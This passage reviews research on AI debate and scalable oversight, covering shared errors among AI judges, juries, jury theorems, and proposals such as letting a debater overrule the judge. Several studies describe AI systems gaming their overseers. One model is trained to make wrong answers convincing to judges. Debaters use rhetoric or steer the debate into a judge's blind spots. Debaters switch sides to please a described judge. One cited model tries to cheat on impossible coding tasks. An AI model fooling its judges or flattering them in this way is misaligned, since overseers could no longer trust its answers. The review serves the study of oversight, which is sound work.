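Laddha and colleagues tested panels of judges drawn from 16 small models, which had to decide whether a solution was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. If three judges of this quality made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that the best judges share most of their mistakes, and the gap between 89.61%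 and 97% supports this. Some of the overlap may come from the scoring, because a program decided which verdicts were correct, and whenever it misread an answer, it would have marked every judge who was right as wrong. The judges could also see the reference answer, so their errors came from failing to check the solution against it, not from gaps in knowledge.

Letting the judges discuss their verdicts did not help either. In groups of three, they criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every group did worse than its strongest member did alone. The researchers suspect that a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge who was right, because the others have little to examine when a verdict is only "correct" or "incorrect".

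### Mistakes that several judges accept

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for errors shared by AI judges of different designs. The judges marked essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria (rubrics), and human ratings were treated as the correct answers. Three judges were language models that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. A user might pair the two kinds, hoping each would catch the other's mistakes.

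The judges mostly failed on the same items. On items where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated the errors too. A developer who used one of these judges to check another's most confident verdicts would therefore have found very few of the mistakes.

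Nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive the judges, whereas Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a model trained to satisfy a judge. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to produce more answers like those it had accepted. The share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

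Other judges, which had taken no part in the training, then assessed the same answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play (%) | Wrong answers accepted after self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

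The wrong answers became more convincing to every judge, including those from other model families. Part of what Zhou calls a shared blind spot is each judge's leniency. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from their individual acceptance rates if their errors had been independent. The correlation between any two judges was between 0.29 and 0.38. The overlap was proportionally larger in a separate test with programming tasks, where 16.4% of the wrong programs were accepted by all three judges, who came from two families. That is 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

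Using several judges during training did more harm than good. When Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that judges from all three model families accepted, the share of its wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. The model also fooled a fourth judge more often, though that judge had no role in the reward.

The change that worked was making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions told it to recompute the answer but not to commit to one first. A judge that truly answers first will accept a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those questions wrong itself. The method therefore requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it made results worse with the smallest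 judge on programming tasks.

The care-home manager could do something similar by sketching her own bathing schedule before reading the advisers' schedule. If she cares about privacy, she would probably schedule one resident per room and notice the difference. If she has the same value error as the advisers, she would probably put two residents in a room as well, and the match would reassure her. Zhou's remedy helps prevent a judge from being swayed by what it reads, but it cannot correct a mistake the judge would have made alone.

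Zhou also points out that these experiments resemble consultancy, since the judge hears from only one model. An opponent might expose some of the errors, depending on whether it finds the wrong answer as convincing as the judges did.

### Same family or different families

Debaters from different developers, unlike two copies of one model, are not guaranteed to be equally strong, so the benefit of using them needs to outweigh that drawback.

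Kim and colleagues estimated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company than for two otherwise similar models from different companies. On Hugging Face, the difference was 6.6 points, and a common base architecture added another 7.6. But on Helm, the rate for two models of average accuracy from different companies was already about 60%, far above the 33% expected by chance. Accuracy also mattered more than company on Helm, where the rate was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

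Models from the same family therefore share somewhat more mistakes, but most of the overlap remains when the families differ. Models from different companies may also be related. One Google model and one model from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described any link between the two models.

In Zhou's results, the Llama judge accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than the Qwen judges, but the Gemma judge accepted slightly more than the model's own judge. A developer could not have told from the family names alone that Llama would be a better check than Gemma.

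Judges from different families do differ more when they rank chatbots. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares four judges, one Gemini model and three Claude models, on two sets of open-ended requests. The judges nearly agreed on one set, but on the other, the Gemini judge and the Claude Sonnet judges ordered 18 to 29% of chatbot pairs differently. Some of this disagreement may be due to answers that were cut short. Such rankings also have no answer key, so the result shows that the families prefer different answers but not which family is mistaken.

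There is less direct evidence from debate. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Elasky and colleagues used a critic and a judge from the same model family in all five pairings, so they could not tell whether a critic from another family would have caught more errors. They have since said that they would run cross-family pairings and that they expect critics and judges from the same family to share failures. Jiang and colleagues paired models from different developers, but they excluded questions that both models initially got wrong, so their results do not show how often such pairs make the same mistake.

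### What is argued and what is measured

Besides shared weights and training data, Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI agents' findings may be wrong together. The agents may have the same architecture, and agents trained against the same reward model (a program that predicts human approval) inherit its biases. The people who review the agents' work share biases too, and a whole field may rely on the same assumptions. The researchers imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave, they may all be wrong. By the panel formula, ten pieces of evidence with a correlation of 0.6 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

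They add that groups of papers can be dependent even when no two papers are correlated. The panel formula would miss the effect of this dependence on a majority vote, since it uses only correlations between pairs. A developer who had checked every pair of judges could still be surprised by how often several failed at once.

Measurements support parts of this argument. Kim and colleagues confirm that models from the same company or with the same architecture make more similar errors, at least on exams. But the central claim, that AI research will be more correlated than human research, is a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite some error rates, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but these rates don't show whether different models go wrong on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models'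 responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative tasks have no wrong answers, though, so this finding doesn't measure shared errors.

### Shared answers and shared value errors

Two models that give the same moral verdict share an error only if that verdict is wrong by some stated standard. If the standard is sound and the models meet it, their agreement is what a developer wants.

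Suppose the two care-home advisers judge 100 proposed schedules acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 90. By the home's charter, both are right on 60 schedules and both wrong on 30, and each is right on five of the ten on which they disagree. Each adviser is therefore 65% accurate, c_exp is 0.545, and k is about 0.78. By an insurer's code that gives most weight to cost and falls, both advisers are right on all 90 schedules on which they agree, so each is 95% accurate and k is about −0.05. The advisers' verdicts are the same in both cases, but they share 30 errors under the charter and none under the insurer's code.

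In a simulation of hiring, firms that used language models often rejected the same applicants. Kim and colleagues had the models rate how well applicants suited various jobs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. The simulation alone cannot show whether the excluded applicants were unsuited to the jobs or the models all undervalued the same kind of applicant.

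To measure the models' errors, the researchers rated 450 of the applications themselves and subtracted their rating from each model's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This task is closer to a question of value than an exam is, because choosing whom to interview involves weighing one quality against another. But both differences are calculated from the same human rating. If a rater was unusually generous to one applicant, both models would appear too harsh, so the differences would be somewhat correlated even if the models had no errors in common. The researchers describe such ratings as subjective.

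Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven of their sets with graded scales. For the essays, average agreement was 0.38 among one group of judges and 0.18 between those judges and the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than the human raters did. The judges may all be harsh in a way that people would consider a mistake. Alternatively, the raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the rubric, or their labels may be noisy. Before calling the pattern a shared value error, an experimenter would have to give the judges those conventions in writing and check whether the difference remained.

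The exam data also include MMLU's short moral scenarios, whose answer key follows ordinary moral standards in the United States. Kim and colleagues averaged across all subjects, but their method could be applied to these questions alone. The scenarios describe conduct that is clearly wrong or clearly not, though, whereas the advisers' error concerns how much weight to give privacy against a saved shift. Two models could answer every scenario correctly and still share that error.

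## Experiments with judges who start out wrong or biased

If the care-home manager regards privacy in the bathroom as a luxury, she makes the same mistake as her advisers, and none of the three has a reason to question it. Several teams have found or created judges who are mistaken before the debate begins. Their experiments measure how often an argument can correct such a judge and how easily a debater can win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. None of the experiments includes debaters who share the judge's mistake.

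### False beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both had sources to cite, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. The judges gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

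| Judges | Correct before and after a debate (%) | Correct before and after a consultancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2, 70.1 | 61.4, 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2, 71.1 | 63.4, 56.0 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0, 69.0 | 59.3, 64.3 |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The difference was 15 points for the mainstream judges. For the sceptical judges it was under 5 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

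The sceptics began only 2 to 4 points behind the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had little effect on their verdicts on particular claims. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still wrongly reject the claim that a homemade cloth mask blocks less than a surgical one. Many judges in both groups were wrong about the claim they were judging, and their verdicts are the ones that matter here.

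Debate was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting those verdicts. The mainstream judges went from a wrong verdict to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions under either procedure. Debate did better because these judges abandoned a correct answer less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where half the consultants were arguing for the wrong side. Judges of either outlook who were wrong and at least 70% confident switched to the right answer in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

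One condition in the consultancies resembles a shared error. In 90 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant was assigned to defend it. Judges ended with the correct answer in only 19% of these sessions, even though they could question the consultant. When a judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the correct one, 75% of judges switched to the correct answer. Mistaken judges' chances of correcting themselves therefore depended heavily on whether the consultant argued against their initial answer.

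Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. The researchers repeated the test on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### False beliefs about unfamiliar discoveries

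Many people have firm opinions about COVID-19, but Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each subject, they wrote a true and a false general view, and ten pairs of specific statements that fitted those views. For example, a judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. About half the judges in each condition held the false general view. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect their verdict in another.

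Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate result is encouraging, but the judges started unusually low, below the 50% that guessing would give on two-option questions. The percentages fit 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 afterwards among 92 judges, and guessing alone would quite often get 53 out of 92. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate moved mistaken judges in the right direction than that it made them reliable.

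In a separate condition, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same subject. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected the judge's general view, this answer should have improved too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, about as high as for judges asked about the debated statement itself. But the rise was not statistically significant, so the debate may have had no effect on these answers.

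The AI judges behaved differently. Most of them already knew the subjects well, so they had little room to improve. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues then instructed judges to hold a true or a false general view. With the false view, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards, and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. Both models improved with the true view, so hearing both sides mostly strengthened whatever they had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with the false view.

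These instructions are an imperfect substitute for a real belief. They told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept that view may have been stubborn, or may only have been following the first instruction.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why AI judges gained so much from debates about hidden stories and so little here. If they are right, the experiments with hidden stories are a poor guide to the care home. The manager already knows that residents will see one another undressed, so an adviser trying to change her mind would have nothing new to tell her.

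### Arguments built to exploit the judge

A judge can also be wrong because of how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story. Each debater set out some of the facts, argued its case and replied to its opponent. Neither could invent evidence.

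The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and reply to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, and left the opponent's speeches as they were. They used four techniques:

- anchoring, which makes early information carry too much weight
- verbosity, because people may mistake length for quality
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing

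They applied each technique to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, which separates the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. The 68 debates consisted of two versions of every combination and one unaltered debate per story. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the culprit.

Let σ(α) be the probability that a judge prefers side A in an unaltered debate, where σ is the logistic function. Rewriting side A's speeches changes this to σ(α + β), and rewriting side B's changes it to σ(α − β). The researchers defined the effect of the techniques as

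Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

The estimated Δ was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This means that if two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the one using a technique would win about 58.6% of the time. The separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, because far fewer people saw each technique.

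Before people saw the altered debates, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each one and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, not of long or technical speeches in general. This selection is reasonable for studying debate, since training would also favour arguments that win. The verbose versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge may have had some legitimate cause to prefer them.

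Only one side used a technique in each debate. Two copies of a model trained by self-play would probably both learn it, and their advantages might then cancel out. But the judge would still pay less attention to the evidence, and if both debaters were mistaken, their shared skill at rhetoric would not help the judge notice.

### Checking an answer one already trusts

A judge who has seen an AI system give many good answers has reason to trust its next one, and this trust is a source of bias. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected that this trust had influenced the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a chat assistant together did much better on exam questions than either did alone.

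In the transcripts for the MMLU exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and the same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. If cross-examining the assistant had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers. The researchers suggest that many people instead gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted whatever the assistant said.

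A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the result. People alone got 57.2% of the questions right. With four options per question, they would score this if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had copied the assistant on the other 57%, and the assistant was right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation probably overestimates the strategy's score, because the assistant was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Hard questions would also lead to longer conversations, which could explain the pattern in the transcripts even if questioning the assistant was useful. On the story questions, where the readers had no time to find the answer themselves, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. But copying the assistant could still explain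 the exam results, and it involves no oversight of the assistant. As the assistant improves, the strategy's score rises, but the person using it still catches only mistakes they could have avoided alone.

Recchia and colleagues followed this with two experiments. In a preliminary one, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Even those who read both arguments were no more accurate than the model alone, so there was no evidence that people could pick out the model's errors in these short debates.

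In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. These questions did not help overall. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

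The manager is in a similar position when her assistant runs on the same model as the advisers. She reads the schedule, checks what the assistant suggests, finds no problem with the staffing figures and becomes more confident. But neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues caution that little can be concluded from their results about more competitive methods.

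### Who still knows the truth

In all these debates, as in most earlier ones, the researchers assigned a debater the correct answer to defend. The debaters also had the information they needed to defend it. GPT-4o had reference sources, and the detective debaters worked from the story and its solution. Carro and colleagues' AI judges were already right about most of the facts on the ten subjects, so Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, very probably was too. Only the judge was mistaken, so the experiments measure whether a well-informed debater can correct the judge while an equally able opponent tries to prevent it.

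When debaters share an error, neither argues against it. The results suggest that this matters a great deal, since few mistaken judges recovered when a consultant defended their mistake. But the consultant, GPT-4o, had been assigned that position. It might have given the correct answer if asked directly, and it may have accidentally revealed something useful when the judge questioned it, which an adviser that truly gives privacy no weight could not do.

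All the mistakes were also about facts. The sceptical judges may have differed from the others in their values as well, perhaps in how far they trust official bodies, but the score measures only whether they were right about the claim.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

If debate cannot reliably correct the judge, another option is to design the procedure so that some of the judge's mistakes do no harm. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes letting one debater, Bob, overrule the judge on a small fraction ε of questions while he tries to defeat a claim by the other debater, Alice.

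The fraction ε, which is also the assumed limit on the judge's errors, refers to a distribution μ that gives the frequency of each question. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions, with R(x) = 1 for a marked question x, and he must keep within the limit

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Suppose the care-home manager faces 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark ten of them. The manager is wrong on exactly ten, all about privacy in the bathroom. Alice claims that the shared-bathing schedule is acceptable, and her case depends on the manager agreeing that saving a shift is worth the loss of privacy. Bob marks that question and answers it the other way, so Alice loses.

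The protection works even if Bob does not know which answers are wrong. He can choose to mark and correct exactly the ten mistakes, and if he plays perfectly, he will choose either that set or one that hurts Alice at least as much. So whenever Alice wins, she would also have won with a manager who made no mistakes.

The drawback is that Bob can also replace correct answers. If Alice has eleven arguments for a true claim, each sufficient on its own and resting on a different question, she still wins because Bob can spoil only ten. If she has only one good argument, he can spoil it, and the procedure will reject a true claim.

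The example assumes that the debate draws on the same questions as the manager's ordinary work. If she answers twelve questions in a debate about bathing, and nine are among the ten she gets wrong, her error rate rises from 1% to 75%. Trained debaters could cause this deliberately, because a debater who needs a wrong answer will look for questions she gets wrong.

The developer then has to decide which questions ε refers to, and both choices have a drawback. If it refers to the manager's ordinary questions, the assumption that she is rarely wrong is believable, and Bob's allowance covers everything she gets wrong about privacy. But it also lets him overrule her on every privacy question, so Alice could never win with a good schedule if its defence depends on a privacy question. If ε refers to the questions that come up in debates, Bob's allowance suits the debate better, but the assumption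 is false, since she is wrong on 75% of those questions, not 1%. Irving also notes that a developer can find out which questions arise in debates by watching trained debaters, but may not know what people's ordinary questions are.

Wei Dai raised a version of this difficulty in the comments. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that knows whether any given program will eventually stop, and letting μ cover all programs equally. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant, so Bob can rewrite them all, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how closely this matched the real case, and Irving's reply did not address the analogy. It seems to apply fairly well to the manager, because her views on privacy are a small part of everything she might be asked.

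Irving suggested to Wei Dai that ε could be estimated by comparing ordinary verdicts with better-resourced ones. This also requires knowing μ, which Irving concedes is hard. The experiment on COVID-19 claims shows why. The correct answers were known, and the judges were wrong 37% of the time before the debates. But Rahman and colleagues had deliberately selected claims that were difficult to judge, and the same people would surely have made fewer mistakes on everyday questions about the disease. Even with a complete answer key, the experiment measured the error rate for one set of questions, not a single ε that would apply to others.

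Writing down Bob's rule is also a problem, because the rule has to cover every question that might arise. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking it about each question separately, resetting its memory each time. The developer would test Cliff on sample questions drawn from μ to check that it does not mark too many. However, Cliff would need to have worked out most of Bob's strategy before the debate began, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

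Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objected that this picture of human error is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. The detective debates support him, since the same stories led to different verdicts when one side changed its style. Irving's model could treat each wording as a separate question. But a trained debater would then look for wordings that mislead the judge, which would widen the gap between ordinary questions and debated ones.

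### Juries

*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) proposes having a jury decide each debate to counter the steering just described, in which debaters direct the argument towards the judge's blind spots. This form of judge hacking requires no bluffing or invented quotations. It can work even if every statement is true, so long as the debate ends on a question that the judge reliably gets wrong. Jurors with different weaknesses might correct one another, because a topic that misleads one may not mislead most of them.

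The mathematics goes back to the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet, whose result is the earliest of those reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If n jurors vote independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. When p is above one half, this rises towards 1 as the jury grows. With p at 0.6, a jury of three is right 65% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. When p is below one half, however, enlarging the jury makes the wrong verdict more certain. With p at 0.4, the same juries are right 35% and 2% of the time.

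Voudouris's warning about shared biases follows from this. Suppose each juror is right on 80% of ordinary questions but only 30% of questions in a blind spot that all the jurors share, and that they vote independently on any given question. These invented figures give the following accuracy:

| Jurors | Ordinary questions (%) | Blind-spot questions (%) | All questions, if 10% fall in the blind spot (%) | All questions, if 50% do (%) |
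|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 21.6 | 82.8 | 55.6 |
| 11 | 98.8 | 7.8 | 89.7 | 53.3 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 |

If one question in ten falls in the blind spot, a developer who tested on a representative set of questions would see accuracy rise from 75% with a single judge to almost 90% with a jury of 11, even though accuracy on the blind-spot questions falls from 30% to 8%. If debaters then learn to steer half of all debates into the blind spot, the jury does slightly worse than the single judge. Laddha and colleagues had found that AI judges who share their mistakes gain almost nothing from voting together. The table shows a worse result on blind-spot questions, where each judge would sometimes answer correctly alone but the jury almost never does.

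Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of AI models. A majority vote among grouped human judges was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These were the largest gains in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate itself. In the pooled data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so the simple vote added about one point and the weighted vote about four. Letting the judges discuss their verdicts did not help, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

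The AI juries came closer to testing a shared error, because the researchers chose how many members would hold the false view. When most judges on a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges held the false view, voting preserved their mistake, and using seven judges instead of three did not significantly improve accuracy. Discussion mostly made the judges conform. In panels of three that did not have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. Lone judges with the true view gave way more often than those with the false view, despite having reported more confidence.

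When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels in which the majority had started with the true view. Their accuracy fell from 93% before the discussion to 82% after it.

Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges who were wrong and in the minority changed their answers more often than those who were right. This gives some support to Voudouris's advice to choose jurors whose errors are unrelated. But Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may have come from the personas rather than the models. They did not test simple voting with mixed panels. Every panel also had at least one judge who held the true view and could object.

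*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which Carro and colleagues also discuss, argues that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A developer would therefore need to test a jury for the care home on the questions its members are most likely to get wrong together. Those questions are hard to find when everyone looking for them has the same blind spot. Adding ten managers who trained on the same crowded wards would make the jury more certain to approve shared bathing, whereas adding a resident's daughter might produce a dissenting vote.

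A dissenting vote is also harder to interpret on a question of value. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* counts moral blind spots among human raters' systematic errors, along with limited attention and faulty reasoning, and treats them all as departures from a quality that is knowable in theory. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values as two separate obstacles to supervising AI. Condorcet's p is the probability that a juror is right, so the theorem cannot be applied until someone has said what the right answer is. If nine of twelve jurors approve the shared baths, the vote count doesn't show whether the nine have a blind spot or the jurors simply disagree about how much privacy is worth.

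## Debates on moral questions with no answer key

Several teams have run debates on moral questions without specifying the right verdicts. They can't count how often the judge is correct, so they record which side a debater chooses, which side wins and how often a model changes its position. These experiments resemble the care home case more than mathematics problems do, but they cannot show whether the debaters' values are sound.

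### Finding out what the debaters believe

Most debate experiments count a debater as lying whenever it defends the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a lie is something the speaker believes to be false. A debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. The researchers therefore measured each debater's beliefs before the debates.

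The researchers collected 300 questions, 250 of them moral or causal scenarios and 50 matters of opinion. One scenario asks whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered every question five times and had to take a side. The researchers treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145.

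Carro and colleagues concede that this is a fairly weak test of belief. The test also removed the questions on which a model wavered. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have.

For each question, the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the debater. When a debater put duty above revenge, for example, they described a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The debater read this description and chose which side to defend. The actual judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never saw the description and was told to be objective.

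### Pleasing the judge and speaking last

When the models were given a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own belief to defend the side that judge would favour, but they rarely did so without a description. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched sides more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

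If a debater knows who is judging, its choice of side is therefore poor evidence of its values. An adviser might defend single bathing only because the care-home manager cares about privacy, or shared bathing only because she considers privacy a luxury.

Speaking second was also an advantage. In one version of the debates, the second debater read its opponent's speech before replying and had the last word in every round. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won far more than that in five of the six pairs. Kovařík and Carey had suggested that a large effect of this kind is a sign that a debate is far from the truth.

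### Arguing for a belief and against it

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, like Khan and colleagues, but gave each model separate ratings for arguing with and against its beliefs. In debates where one model spoke after the other, o3 had an overall rating of 107.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 6.0, so o3 should win about 64% of their debates. But their ratings were nearly equal when each argued for its own belief. Claude's overall rating was lower mainly because it did badly when defending answers it did not believe.

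By contrast, when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief, it more often chose the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a claim one does not believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

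The judge's own leanings may explain why the better-rated arguments lost. In debates where both models spoke at once, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters varied and each argued both sides. The debaters also shared some beliefs. For example, they consistently ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared this ranking, the side the debaters believed would usually win no matter how well anyone argued for it.

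Making every model argue both sides doesn't remove this problem, because the judge may prefer the side the model believes. A better test would have two equally skilled debaters defend the same answer, one that believes it and one that doesn't, and compare how often each wins.

### When both debaters believe the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues take the persuasion result as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they found that debaters are more persuasive when arguing for the side they believe, and that side may be wrong. If both debaters hold the same mistaken belief, the one assigned the correct answer has to argue against its belief while its opponent argues for its own. The correct answer may then get the less persuasive advocate. The study did not test this inference, since it had no standard for deciding which beliefs were mistaken.

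Suppose, to use an invented figure, that arguing for one's own belief is worth 100 Elo points, the debaters are otherwise equal, and the judge has no leaning. The correct answer then wins 64% of the time when both debaters believe it, but only 36% of the time when both believe the wrong answer. An experimenter who tested assigned sides mostly on questions that the debaters get right would therefore overestimate how well the method corrects errors they share.

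The quality ratings leave some room for doubt. An adviser assigned to defend single bathing might argue more clearly and with more evidence because it does not believe in the practice. But a manager judging the debate might ignore the better argument if they already favour shared baths.

### Judges on questions that divide people

A model that sounds balanced in conversation may take sides as a judge. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, cultural norms and matters of taste. The models often called a question debatable when they answered it directly. As judges, they could declare a tie but were much more likely to pick a winner.

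For four of the five models, the share of neutral responses to moral dilemmas was 30 to 67 percentage points lower in verdicts after a debate than in direct answers. For the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, it was only 3 points lower. The debaters were assigned sides, so these figures measure the judge's willingness to declare a tie, not the debaters' own neutrality.

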